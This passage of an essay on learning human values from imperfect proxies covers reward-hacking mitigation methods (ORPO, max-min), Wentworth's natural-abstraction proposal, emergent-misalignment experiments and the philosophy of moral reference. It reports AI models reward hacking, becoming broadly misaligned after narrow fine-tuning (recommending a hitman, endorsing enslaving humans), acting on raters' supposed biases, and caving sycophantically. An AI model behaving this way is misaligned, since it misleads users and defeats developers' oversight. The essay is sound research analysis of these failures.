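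| Environment | Reference, true | ORPO, true | Max-min, true | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Diabetes (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

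Max-min had the better worst case throughout, but ORPO earned more true reward in the traffic, chatbot and tomato tests. This trade-off is expected, since the true reward in these tests wasn't the worst one possible. For the chatbot, Liu and colleagues also tried averaging five reward models, which scored 16.12, lower than both max-min and ORPO.

Every max-min policy earned more true reward than the reference, but its worst case is below 0, so the improvement was not guaranteed. Training also failed to fully maximise the minimum, since a policy that copies the reference has a minimum of 0.

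Part of the problem is measuring χ². In most of the environments, both methods estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's original classifier barely learned, and that its loss in the traffic environment stayed at about 1.4, the value expected from guessing. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported accurate estimates in the diabetes simulation. When Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's classifier for longer, the worst cases improved, but the true reward fell in the traffic and tomato environments. The original method's success in those two environments may therefore be partly due to a penalty that wasn't working as intended.

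Even the better estimates look rough. In the tomato environment, where the researchers could count visits to each square, the worst-case scores for different values of r fit the formula fairly well. In traffic, one policy's worst case goes from −2,795 at an r of 0.1 to −268 at 0.3 and −82 at 0.5, and no combination of proxy score and χ² gives all three. The traffic scores are better evidence for comparing the methods' robustness than for estimating how bad the worst case is.

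A second version of max-min assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. This excludes many implausible rewards. Liu and colleagues tried it in two environments, and the worst case rose above 0 in both, to +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic. But they had included only the proxy's features. When they used the features of the true reward, which include journey time and political cost, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the earlier guarantee had depended on leaving out something people cared about.

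### Where r comes from

The formula needs an accurate value for r, the proxy's correlation with the true reward, which nobody observes. Liu and colleagues chose the r that gave the best worst-case score in each environment. This avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't show that the chosen r is correct. A higher r excludes more of the bad rewards, which can improve the worst-case score even if the actual correlation is lower.

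The choice of r matters a lot in practice. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies with nine values of r in each of four environments, and by their figures only 13 of the 36 policies beat the reference. In the traffic environment, only those with an r of 0.3 or 0.4 did. ORPO did about as well, beating the reference in 15 of 36 cases, though they note that matching its λ to the same values of r confined λ to a narrow range.

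A designer who can measure the true reward in some cases can estimate r from them. If 100 such cases give a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. If r is 0.72 rather than 0.8, the guaranteed improvement for a χ² of 2 falls from +0.2 to about +0.02.

It may be impossible to measure the true reward for human values. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a learned reward with a small average error must have a high correlation (r) with the true reward. If its mean squared error is 20% of the true reward's variance, for example, r is at least 0.8. But that error is measured against the true reward, and a designer can only check predictions against ratings or other labels. A model that predicts thumbs-ups perfectly has an r of 1 with thumbs-ups, even if its correlation with welfare is low. Even the "true" reward in the chatbot test was another reward model, and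 Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it because they found that a chatbot could hack it.

The correlations between several signals also provide a way to estimate r, provided that the signals' errors are independent. In the earlier example, anger inflated both shares and replies, so the platform estimated r at 0.95 when it was actually 0.83. With a proxy score of 1 and a χ² of 5, the platform would calculate a guaranteed improvement of 0.33, but the real minimum would be about −0.29.

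### Behaviour the reference policy never shows

Both guarantees require that the new policy never does anything the reference policy never did. Since r describes only the reference's behaviour, it puts no limit on the true reward anywhere else. Suppose Alice's household robot has never cooked with peanuts. Her ratings of its meals, and therefore r, would be the same whether she loves peanuts or has a fatal allergy to them.

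Even a small amount of such behaviour removes the guarantee. In the tomato environment, the ORPO policy spent 0.025% of its time on behaviour that Liu and colleagues hadn't seen from the reference policy, and the max-min policy spent about 0.001%. If the worst possible reward for that behaviour were −10,000, ORPO's worst case would fall from −1.51 to about −4.0 and max-min's from −1.37 to about −1.5. If the reward had no lower limit, neither policy would have a finite worst case.

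Such behaviour is also hard to detect outside a small grid. Liu and colleagues found none in the pandemic and diabetes simulations, but they warn that their classifier may have missed it.

An alternative is to assume a limit on the proxy's error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a bound for errors that always stay within a range of width M. If the new policy's KL divergence from the original is d, the gap between proxy and true reward can change by at most M√(d/2). If M is 0.5 and d is 0.08, a proxy gain of 0.15 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.05. But the designer must know M even for situations nobody has examined, and Laidlaw and colleagues argue that in many realistic cases a proxy can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

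Staying close to the reference policy also rules out good behaviour that is new. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) used an objective like ORPO's to rank three policies in each of four grid worlds. One policy was safe, one hacked the reward and one was trained on the true reward. In many cases, no value of the penalty weight λ ranked the policy trained on the true reward first, because a penalty weak enough to allow the improvement also allowed the hack. In a tomato-watering world, a suitable λ existed in at most 3 of 10 runs with the χ² penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues had got much better results with tomato watering, but their reference policy was trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added, so it already did most of what a good policy would do.

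New feedback could help where a penalty can't. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes correcting the proxy instead of keeping it fixed, and proves under its assumptions that the best policy for the repaired proxy does at least as well as the reference policy. Alice's robot could ask her about peanuts before cooking with them, but this works only if she knows about her allergy.

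## Using imperfect labels to select a concept the model already has

A robot that had first read millions of pages about food and illness might suspect an allergy that Alice didn't know she had. In *Alignment By Default*, a 2020 post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth considers whether such knowledge could make up for bad labels. A model would first learn concepts by predicting data, without anyone telling it what is good. Labels such as ratings would then only have to select one of these concepts, which takes far less information than teaching a concept from scratch.

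### Trees and values

Wentworth starts with a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It could predict everything they do, so in one sense it contains their values. But nobody could use it to pursue those values without knowing which features of the simulation correspond to them. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest contains trees, but it has no labels showing which molecules make them up.

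In neural networks, by contrast, researchers often find that a single neuron or a simple pattern of activity responds to trees, even if the network was only trained to predict. Wentworth proposes that this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners would form because it summarises the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a trunk makes no predictable difference to someone across the field, so a network with limited capacity does better by storing a summary than by storing those positions.

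Wentworth expects people to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, as one component of the information in a natural abstraction. It seems doubtful that any simple concept captures human values, because they are a jumble of heuristics that happened to help our ancestors reproduce, but Wentworth replies that trees are a biological jumble too.

He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. If they did, he gave a 10–20% chance that training on labels would then produce an aligned system. Multiplying these gives 7–14%. His overall estimate was about 10%, or maybe half that in the long run, as AI systems design their successors.

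The second figure is low because the labels must be good enough to pick out human values, but too noisy for the model to work out how people produced them. If the model can work that out, it will do better by predicting the labelling process, which is the proxy the developer wanted to avoid. Wentworth warned that there may be no labels that meet both conditions.

He later said that the post had failed to distinguish two claims. He endorses the claim that the things people value are natural abstractions, and raised his estimate for this to at least 85%. He is agnostic about whether "human values" is itself a natural abstraction, partly because values differ so much between cultures. This is a significant retreat, because a model could have clear concepts of health, friendship and freedom but no concept of how much of one a person would give up for another. Labels would then have to teach it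 the trade-offs, which were the hard part of Bob's case.

### Counting mismatches

An invented example shows how labels select a concept. Suppose a model has a concept of "value", meaning what is good by a person's own values, and a concept of "approval", meaning what she would approve of. A developer collects 1,000 yes-or-no approval labels, and 50 of them depart from value. Training assumes that 5% of labels are errors, so each label has a probability of 0.95 under a concept that matches it and 0.05 under one that doesn't. Each mismatch therefore costs a concept

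log₂(0.95/0.05) ≈ 4.25 bits

where one bit is a factor of two in probability. "Approval" has no mismatches and "value" has 50, so "approval" leads by about 212 bits. A preference for simpler concepts could reverse this only if "value" took at least 212 fewer bits to specify. Allowing for a 5% error rate doesn't rescue "value", because "approval" explains the same labels without any errors.

With fewer labels, simplicity can matter. The lead over "value" grows by about 0.21 bits per label, so if "value" is 20 bits simpler, it stays ahead for the first 94 labels. The labels must also rule out unrelated concepts. Suppose "politeness" is as simple as "value" but mismatches 30% of the labels. "Value" then gains about 1.06 bits on "politeness" per label and is 20 bits ahead after 19 labels. If a 20-bit lead is enough to rule out "politeness", Wentworth's window in this example runs from 19 to 94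 labels.

Noise makes the window longer. If a random 30% of labels are wrong and training assumes this error rate, both comparisons take about nine times as many labels, and the window runs from roughly 164 to 818 labels. But noise can't create a window if "value" is no simpler than "approval", because "approval" is then ahead from the start.

### When different kinds of label help

Now suppose the developer collects labels for approval, pleasure and stated preference for each of 1,000 outcomes. Each signal differs from value on a different 5% of the outcomes.

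| Concept | Mismatches: approval labels | Mismatches: pleasure labels | Mismatches: stated-preference labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Approval | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Whatever the label's source measures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Value" now has 50 fewer mismatches than "approval", an advantage of about 212 bits, and it has the same advantage over "pleasure" and "stated preference". No single proxy explains the other two as well as "value" does.

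But a concept that tracks each label's source has no mismatches. It leads "value" by about 637 bits before any penalty for its extra complexity, and that penalty may be small, because a model that already has all three concepts only needs a rule for when to use each one. If the rule takes an extra 50 bits to describe, the source-tracking concept overtakes "value" after about 80 labels from each source. The developer could hide the sources, but the model may be able to infer them, since an end-of-day review reads differently from a rating given mid-conversation.

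The signals also need to make different errors. If each signal departs from value in 50 cases and each pair shares k of them, "approval" has 200 − 4k mismatches, so it fits the signals better than "value" once they share more than a quarter of their errors. Even a smaller overlap can lead to the wrong concept. Suppose a false belief, like Alice's belief that wheat is safe for her, makes all three signals wrong in the same 10 cases. "Value" still fits better than "approval", with 150 mismatches to 160, but a concept such as "what seems good to people", which includes the false belief, has only 120 mismatches and beats "value" by about 127 bits.

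Training on diverse labels favours the concept of human value over its proxies when the labels' errors are mostly separate, the model can't exploit differences between the sources, and the model has no concept that captures the errors the labels share. The last condition is hard to meet because a model that predicts people well needs to represent their mistaken beliefs.

Wentworth accepts a similar objection. A good predictor would probably have several concepts of what different groups say about values, and one of these would fit labels based on people's statements better than its concept of the values themselves. He expects the approach to fail mostly for this reason, even if natural abstractions exist. A developer could try to suppress these rival concepts during training, but would first have to find them.

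### Inferring values from other values

The selected concept also has to apply to situations that nobody has labelled. de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that this is easier than it looks because people's values have a rational structure. For example, most people have never shown that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, but anyone can predict it from the fact that they value their health.

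On this account, the value a person places on an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake, and each Impact term is the difference she expects o to make through some further outcome xᵢ. Suppose Miriam considers catching flu 100 points worse than not catching it, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 30% to 10%. Being vaccinated is then worth 20 points to her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. A system could infer this without ever seeing her choose a vaccine. It could also reason backwards from seeing her get one to her wish to avoid flu.

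If this is right, values have a structure and are not an arbitrary list, and a concept of them could be simple enough to help Wentworth's proposal. But the same structure also makes proxies such as approval easier to predict. Miriam will approve of the vaccine, and say she wants it, for the same reasons that she values it, so her reasoning gives no grounds for choosing "value" over "approval".

The formula also uses the person's own beliefs, including false ones, so by this measure Alice values toast made from wheat. de Font-Reaulx illustrates the problem with the example of a smoker who falsely believes smoking is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help such a person smoke. Replacing false beliefs with accurate ones would give something closer to the informed preferences that Fumagalli defends, but would also be a choice about what the target is.

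Some experimental evidence supports the idea that the right concepts make values easier to learn. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) trained agents on ten aspects of human values, such as honesty and fairness. Agents whose representations of actions were more like people's explored more safely and generalised better. But the rewards were people's value judgements, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would learn anything beyond those judgements.

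### Narrow training with broad effects

The best evidence that a small set of examples can select a broad concept comes from experiments that selected a bad one. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. When asked unrelated questions, the model sometimes recommended hiring a hitman or said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

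When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, the model didn't become broadly misaligned in the same way, so the flawed code alone doesn't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. They also found the effect in a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been further trained to be a well-behaved assistant.

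In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the concept behind this misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, on some of GPT-4o's pre-training data. One feature became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, and it normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

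Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, even though a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training may be drawing on a representation the model already has. Wentworth hoped training would work this way, but here it would have selected the wrong concept.

Their results also show that labels can do harm even when most of them are correct. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of health answers were subtly incorrect, though for code, 75% of the examples had to be insecure. Errors that share a cause, unlike random errors, can favour a concept other than the intended one.

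Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the mechanism more directly on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf told the model that a speaker was either reckless or careful, then had it read identical text. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a small set of directions. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random ones had no effect. Adding Nadaf's directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

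Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also made the model more broadly misaligned, as expected if varied examples favour the concept they share. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so suppressing a rival concept may remove something the developer wanted to teach. Nadaf studied only one model, which had already been through alignment training, so it isn't clear that the directions came from pre-training.

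### Selecting good behaviour

Labels can have broad good effects too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5% of a model's training data with health conversations in which they rewarded beneficial behaviour. The resulting model scored higher than one trained with the same amount of computing power on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its average across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking was 40.0%, up from 13.6%.

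This is good evidence that training in one area can improve behaviour in others, but weaker evidence that the training selected a concept of value. It could instead have selected the concept of "what a careful evaluator would want to see", which could produce the same improvements because evaluators wrote the standards for both the training and the tests.

A smaller study suggests that models also pick up the ethical theory behind their labels. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answers revised to fit one of four sets of principles. Three came from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and the fourth made the AI subordinate to humans. Training on safety examples about only harassment or only illegal acts made the model safer in general under all four sets. But a model trained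 on consequentialist answers also agreed more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones.

The four sets of principles also differed in how well they generalised to new kinds of cases, and those that did best on ordinary safety tests didn't always generalise best. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that the model represents some ethical outlooks more robustly than others before fine-tuning. If so, the concept that best fits the labels may not generalise best.

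### How well the evidence holds up

A single concept of good and evil does not seem to control all of a model's behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores on different alignment evaluations correlated only weakly across OpenAI's models, at 0.107 on average. That is more than chance would produce, so the behaviours have something in common, but the correlation would be much higher if a single concept controlled them.

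Emergent misalignment may also be harder to reverse than it seemed when Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it in 35 training steps, with four examples of secure code in each. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, which suggests that the examples acted on something broader than code.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) initially saw an equally fast recovery in a Qwen model that had learned to give risky financial advice. After only 40 good examples, the model became aligned and then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched their lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared. The labels may have been teaching something as superficial as length. This study used one model and different data, so it doesn't refute the earlier result.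 But it shows how easily researchers can credit labels with selecting a moral concept when something simpler would explain the change.

Researchers also disagree about when emergent misalignment appears. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appears late, after a model has mostly learned its narrow task, and that stopping early usually avoids it. Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early is a simple solution, because in their experiments the model kept improving at the task after misalignment had begun to rise. If such broad changes do come late, that is a problem for Wentworth's proposal, which needs the labels to select a broad concept before the model learns the labels' details.

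### Whether models separate value from opinion

None of these experiments compares what is good with what people say is good. Models do represent moral ideas. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a simple classifier for each of six moral themes, such as care, fairness and loyalty, on the internal activity of base models with up to 7 billion parameters. The six resulting directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26 in the main comparison (0 would mean unrelated and 1 identical), compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds separate directions for moral themes and reports that their arrangement matches human judgements.

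That match is ambiguous for value learning, because a model that represented only people's moral opinions would match human judgements at least as well as one that represented values. Reblitz-Richardson's classifiers learned to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones, so they show that a model can detect moral content, but not that it represents the right answers to moral questions.

The closest evidence concerns facts, where researchers can check the answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found that pushing a model's activity towards truthfulness made its answers more accurate but did little to stop it from abandoning them when a user objected. Pushing against sycophancy stopped this, with little effect on accuracy. This is encouraging because it means the model represents what is true and what the user wants to hear in largely separate ways.

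Values may differ from facts here, since there is no agreed answer for the user's opinion to contradict. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. A Gemma model represented the two in a fairly unified way, while a Llama model represented them more separately. A method that separates truth from agreement with the user in one model may therefore fail to separate value from agreement in another.

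Even when a model has the right concept, finding it can be difficult. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches, without human labels, for a set of labels that are consistent and that the model can easily predict from each other. The method did no better than chance when the hidden rule was to prefer poems containing the word "sun", because that rule isn't part of the model's concept of good poetry.

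Such methods tend to find the most prominent concept when several are available. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) reports that most methods sorted political statements by political leaning when the goal was to sort them by factual accuracy. The methods also assigned about as much confidence to contested political claims as to mathematical ones. Combining many predictors, or adding labels from easier tasks, helped only in some cases. If popular opinion is more prominent in a model than value is, a search for value could easily return opinion, and without reliable labels nobody would notice the error.

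*Diff Mining* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can learn to serve its raters. It re-examines a model that researchers had trained to have 52 biases based on false claims about what AI reward models like, such as chocolate in recipes. When the method examined the model with Spanish text, words about colour stood out, which matched a bias the researchers had held out for testing. The general theme of reward models also showed up. The training was artificial, but it shows that a model can act on the concept of "what the rater likes", including the rater's supposed mistakes.

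### Having a concept and acting on it

A model may represent a value well and still not act on it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with a direction that represented honesty in the original model raised the honesty score to 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the method, well above the score before fine-tuning.

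The fine-tuned model had therefore kept a usable representation of honesty while becoming less honest. Steering left 24.2% or 20.8% of its answers misaligned, so restoring one value didn't restore the others. Similarly, a test that found a concept of human values inside a model wouldn't show whether the concept guided the model's behaviour.

Wentworth's 70% estimate was for a model having the concept of human values, and his 10–20% estimate was for the model acting on it. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a small amount of training evidently changed which existing concept guided a model. This makes the second step look easier than it did in 2020, but it doesn't make it more likely that the concept will be human values.

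Trying several training methods and keeping the systems that behave well doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth expects developers to do this, and considers deception the main way it would fail, even if no system intends to deceive. The developers' impressions of each system are another set of labels, and "what looks good to the developers" fits them perfectly. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was much like this, but used users' impressions instead.

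## Ant larvae, heat and moral terms: fixing a target without defining it by a signal

People also judge their own values from impressions, and they often revise those judgements. A man may say that he thought he wanted a promotion but found it disappointing, or that he spent years pursuing his parents' ambitions instead of his own. According to a 2024 proposal that takes such remarks literally, people have beliefs about their own values, and the pleasure or disgust they feel is evidence that can correct those beliefs.

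The proposal combines two puzzles. The first is the is-ought gap. Facts about the world don't seem to settle what anyone should value, so it is unclear what could count as evidence about values. The second is how the brain's reward signals relate to people's values, since these signals help shape what people pursue but clearly aren't the values themselves. If reward is evidence about values, that helps with both puzzles, because it gives us a source of evidence about values and explains how reward relates to them.

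### A diner's disgust

Suppose a diner tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. Then someone tells her that they are ant larvae. She pictures them squirming, feels disgusted, and thinks less of the dish. She then hears that escamoles are very healthy. Because she already believes that health is valuable, she thinks better of them again, without any new feeling. Finally, she reflects that she is automatically averse to putting insects in her mouth. She would probably have felt disgusted whatever her values were, so she discounts the feeling.

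Statisticians call this last step "explaining away". Learning of one cause for an observation makes the observation weaker evidence of another cause. Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the diner starts out 70% confident that she values the dish, and thinks she would feel disgust with probability 0.1 if she valued it and 0.8 if she didn't. After she feels disgust, the probability that she values it is

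(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.23

Now suppose she also has a reflex that independently causes disgust 90% of the time. She avoids disgust only if neither the reflex nor her values cause it, so its probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91 if she values the dish and 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98 if she doesn't. The result is

(0.7 × 0.91) / (0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 0.68

which is almost where she started. The disgust is just as unpleasant, but it tells her very little.

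This depends on her being right about the reflex. If she is only 50% sure at first that she has it, the answer is 0.57, and feeling disgust raises her confidence in the reflex to 75%. A diner who wanted to seem adventurous could therefore blame a reflex for a reaction that came from her values. She would do better to look for evidence outside the meal, such as whether a rubber cockroach in a clean glass also disgusts her.

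The calculation also assumes that disgust counts against a dish. If the diner swapped the first two probabilities, so that disgust was likely when she valued something, the same feeling would raise her confidence from 70% to 95%. She can't work out from her feelings which way round the probabilities go. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty with behaviour, and both cases need the same kind of normative assumption. The assumption is very plausible here, but needing it means that reward alone isn't enough to bridge the is-ought gap.

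### Whether there is anything to learn about

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, agrees that people's desires shift as they learn and think, but he objects to calling this learning *about* their values. That phrase suggests that there is a fact about what they value and that their beliefs are getting closer to it. Byrnes doesn't think desires converge in this way. The diner might love escamoles this year and give up eating animals the next, without either attitude being a better estimate of a value that existed all along.

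The proposal's defence is only partial. When another reader asked where values come from, as opposed to beliefs about them, the reply was that "human values" aren't a single thing. Some of a person's estimates may correspond to something real while others don't. Someone can be wrong about where the dog is in her flat and still have a belief about a real dog, but if there's no dog, her belief isn't about anything. According to the reply, nobody yet understands what would have to exist for an estimate of value to be about something real.

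But convergence alone is a poor test. A smoker's desires can converge firmly on cigarettes, though this reflects a craving rather than a value. A moving dog is real even though beliefs about its location never converge. A more informative test would be whether the supposed value predicts anything else, such as whether the diner is glad a year later that she ignored her disgust. Psychologists approach construct validity this way.

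For the proposal to work, reward must point to values without defining them. One reader suggested that "real human values" could be the reward a person would feel in each possible situation, then admitted that only a small part of this seemed actually good. Philosophers of language have described how a feeling can point to something without defining it.

### Heat and the feeling of heat

In Cronbach and Meehl's example of temperature, the feeling of heat was a starting point that better measures could override. Kripke (1980) argues in *Naming and Necessity* that the sensation fixed what the word "heat" refers to without giving the word's meaning. "Heat" referred to whatever was causing the sensation, which turned out to be the motion of molecules.

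If nothing capable of feeling had ever evolved, lava would still have been hot, because its molecules would have moved just as fast. Similarly, if people's nerves were rewired so that fires felt cold, fires would still be hot. But if "heat" meant "whatever causes this sensation", there would have been no heat in a world without feeling creatures. Kripke calls a term like "heat", which stands for the same thing in every possible situation, a rigid designator. People use the sensation to find heat in the actual world, but after that, what the word refers to no longer depends on the sensation.

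If "value" works like this, people may have first identified what they value by how it felt, and can still discover that some of what feels good has no value to them. A drug that made everything pleasant wouldn't make everything valuable, just as a fever that makes a room feel cold doesn't cool the room.

Kripke thinks pain differs from heat, because something can feel hot without being hot, but anything that feels like pain is pain. A hedonist treats value as Kripke treats pain, whereas the 2024 proposal treats it as he treats heat. This distinction doesn't settle which of them is right, but it does show that starting from a feeling doesn't commit anyone to hedonism.

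The comparison with heat is also weak because the sensation of heat usually has one kind of cause, while pleasure comes from sugar, praise, music and the end of a headache. "Whatever causes this feeling" might refer to a long list of things, or to some event in the brain that nobody would call a value. A single feeling may therefore not be enough to fix the target, which is a reason to use several clues.

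### Whatever fills the role

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) explains how a collection of clues can define a term. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. Nobody has defined "X", but the guests can follow the story, because X is whoever did what X does in it. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they can deduce that X is Plum.

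Lewis writes the definition as

t = ιx T[x]

which means that t is the one thing x that makes the story T true. If the detective gets a detail wrong, such as the time Y went to the attic, the names still apply to the people who come nearest to fitting the story, provided that they fit it well enough and nobody else fits it equally well.

Lewis applies this to mental states such as pain. The story consists of platitudes, things everybody knows about what causes pain and what people in pain do. He requires only that most of them be true.

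Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, extend the method to moral terms. Their story is folk morality, which has three kinds of clause. Input clauses connect ordinary descriptions to moral ones, for example that killing is typically wrong. Internal clauses connect moral terms to each other, for example that the best option is always permissible. Output clauses connect moral beliefs to behaviour, for example that people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. An action y is then right if and only if

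∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [y has xᵢ & T(x₁, …, xₙ)]

where T is folk morality with every moral term replaced by a variable, and xᵢ is the variable that replaced "rightness". In words, an action is right if it has the property that fills the rightness role. No moral term appears in the definition.

Their main argument for this view is that it explains how philosophers argue. Critics of utilitarianism point out that it permits punishing the innocent, demands too much and ignores the special claims of one's own children. Utilitarians try to show that these implications are acceptable on reflection. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians succeeded on every point, they would have nothing left to prove.

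Lewis's method could also be used on a person's values. The platitudes might include that people usually pursue what they value, enjoy getting it and endorse it on reflection, and that they are sometimes mistaken about it. Lewis himself held a different theory of value. In *Dispositional theories of value*, he identifies values with what people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. *What Would Lewis Do?* quotes his own label for this position, "subjectivism with bells and whistles".

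Pleasure, choice and approval all appear in this account, but nobody adds them up. On the construction view, Bob's scores are ingredients of the answer. In Lewis's method they are more like clues, which help to identify the answer but aren't part of it, as the blood on the wallpaper helps to identify Plum.

### Goods that sustain one another

Jackson and Pettit tie the meaning of moral terms to what people believe, at least after reflection. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, allows a term to refer to something that most of its users badly misunderstand. Roughly, a term refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include teaching, deference to experts and reliable ways of recognising easy cases. Boyd says that the property then regulates the use of the term.

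The property needn't be simple. Boyd compares it to health, which has no short definition. A healthy person tends to have many features that occur together because they support each other or because the same processes maintain them all. Boyd calls this a homeostatic property cluster, and thinks biological species are clusters too. We learn which features belong to the cluster through research, and the findings in medicine are sometimes surprising.

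Boyd suggests that moral goodness is a cluster of goods that satisfy important human needs, probably including friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, artistic expression and physical recreation. In moderation, these goods support each other, and practices such as mutual respect and political democracy help to unite them. An action is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens whatever unites them. Boyd compares this to designing a car, where economy, comfort and performance conflict at the extremes but a good engineer can improve them together.

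Boyd's cluster doesn't need the hidden factor that the three-signal formula assumes. Friendship and health could be correlated just because each promotes the other. The formula uses only the correlations, so it would still return loadings, and you couldn't tell from a good fit whether a hidden factor or mutual promotion had produced the data. If Boyd is right about the cluster's structure, though, goodness might be what Wentworth calls a natural abstraction, because knowing that some of the goods are present would help to predict the rest.

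The members of the cluster are goods, not signals. A smile may be evidence that someone has a friend, but Boyd's theory doesn't count smiles as part of goodness. The theory concerns what is morally good for people in general, so it would need adapting to cover what one person values. Boyd presents it as a worked example that makes moral realism plausible, not as a proof, and acknowledges that it depends on optimistic claims about human psychology and society.

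### Near-ties and empty roles

Suppose there are ten platitudes about value, and that enjoyment satisfies seven of them and informed endorsement satisfies a different set of seven. If seven is enough, Lewis's rule for ties implies that "value" names nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons.

An eleventh platitude could be that something can matter to a person who will never experience it, such as how her children fare after her death. Informed endorsement satisfies this platitude and enjoyment doesn't, so adding it would put endorsement ahead by eight to seven. The result depends on which platitudes are on the list, much as Bob's ranking depended on which states the researchers had included. Lewis says that nearness is hard to analyse but easy to understand, though it is less easy to understand in this case than in a murder story.

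Some platitudes may also be compulsory. Lewis allows that one could be so important that a candidate that fails it doesn't come near to fitting the story. If "people can be mistaken about what they value" has this status, a theory that equates value with whatever people choose is wrong, however many other platitudes it satisfies. Someone has to decide which platitudes are compulsory, but that decision is about how people use the word, so surveys and arguments can inform it in a way they can't inform the choice of an arbitrary weight.

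Boyd expects borderline cases and doesn't regard them as a defect. When one species is splitting into two, there may be no fact about which species some animals belong to, and a sharper definition would hide how evolution works. He thinks precision in such cases means describing how they resemble typical ones and how they differ. For Bob, this might mean reporting that he would both enjoy the cake and regret eating it, instead of calculating a single score. But Boyd's account of reference covers only cases where using a term gives people access to one property and not to others. It doesn't settle what a term refers to if two different clusters regulate its use equally.

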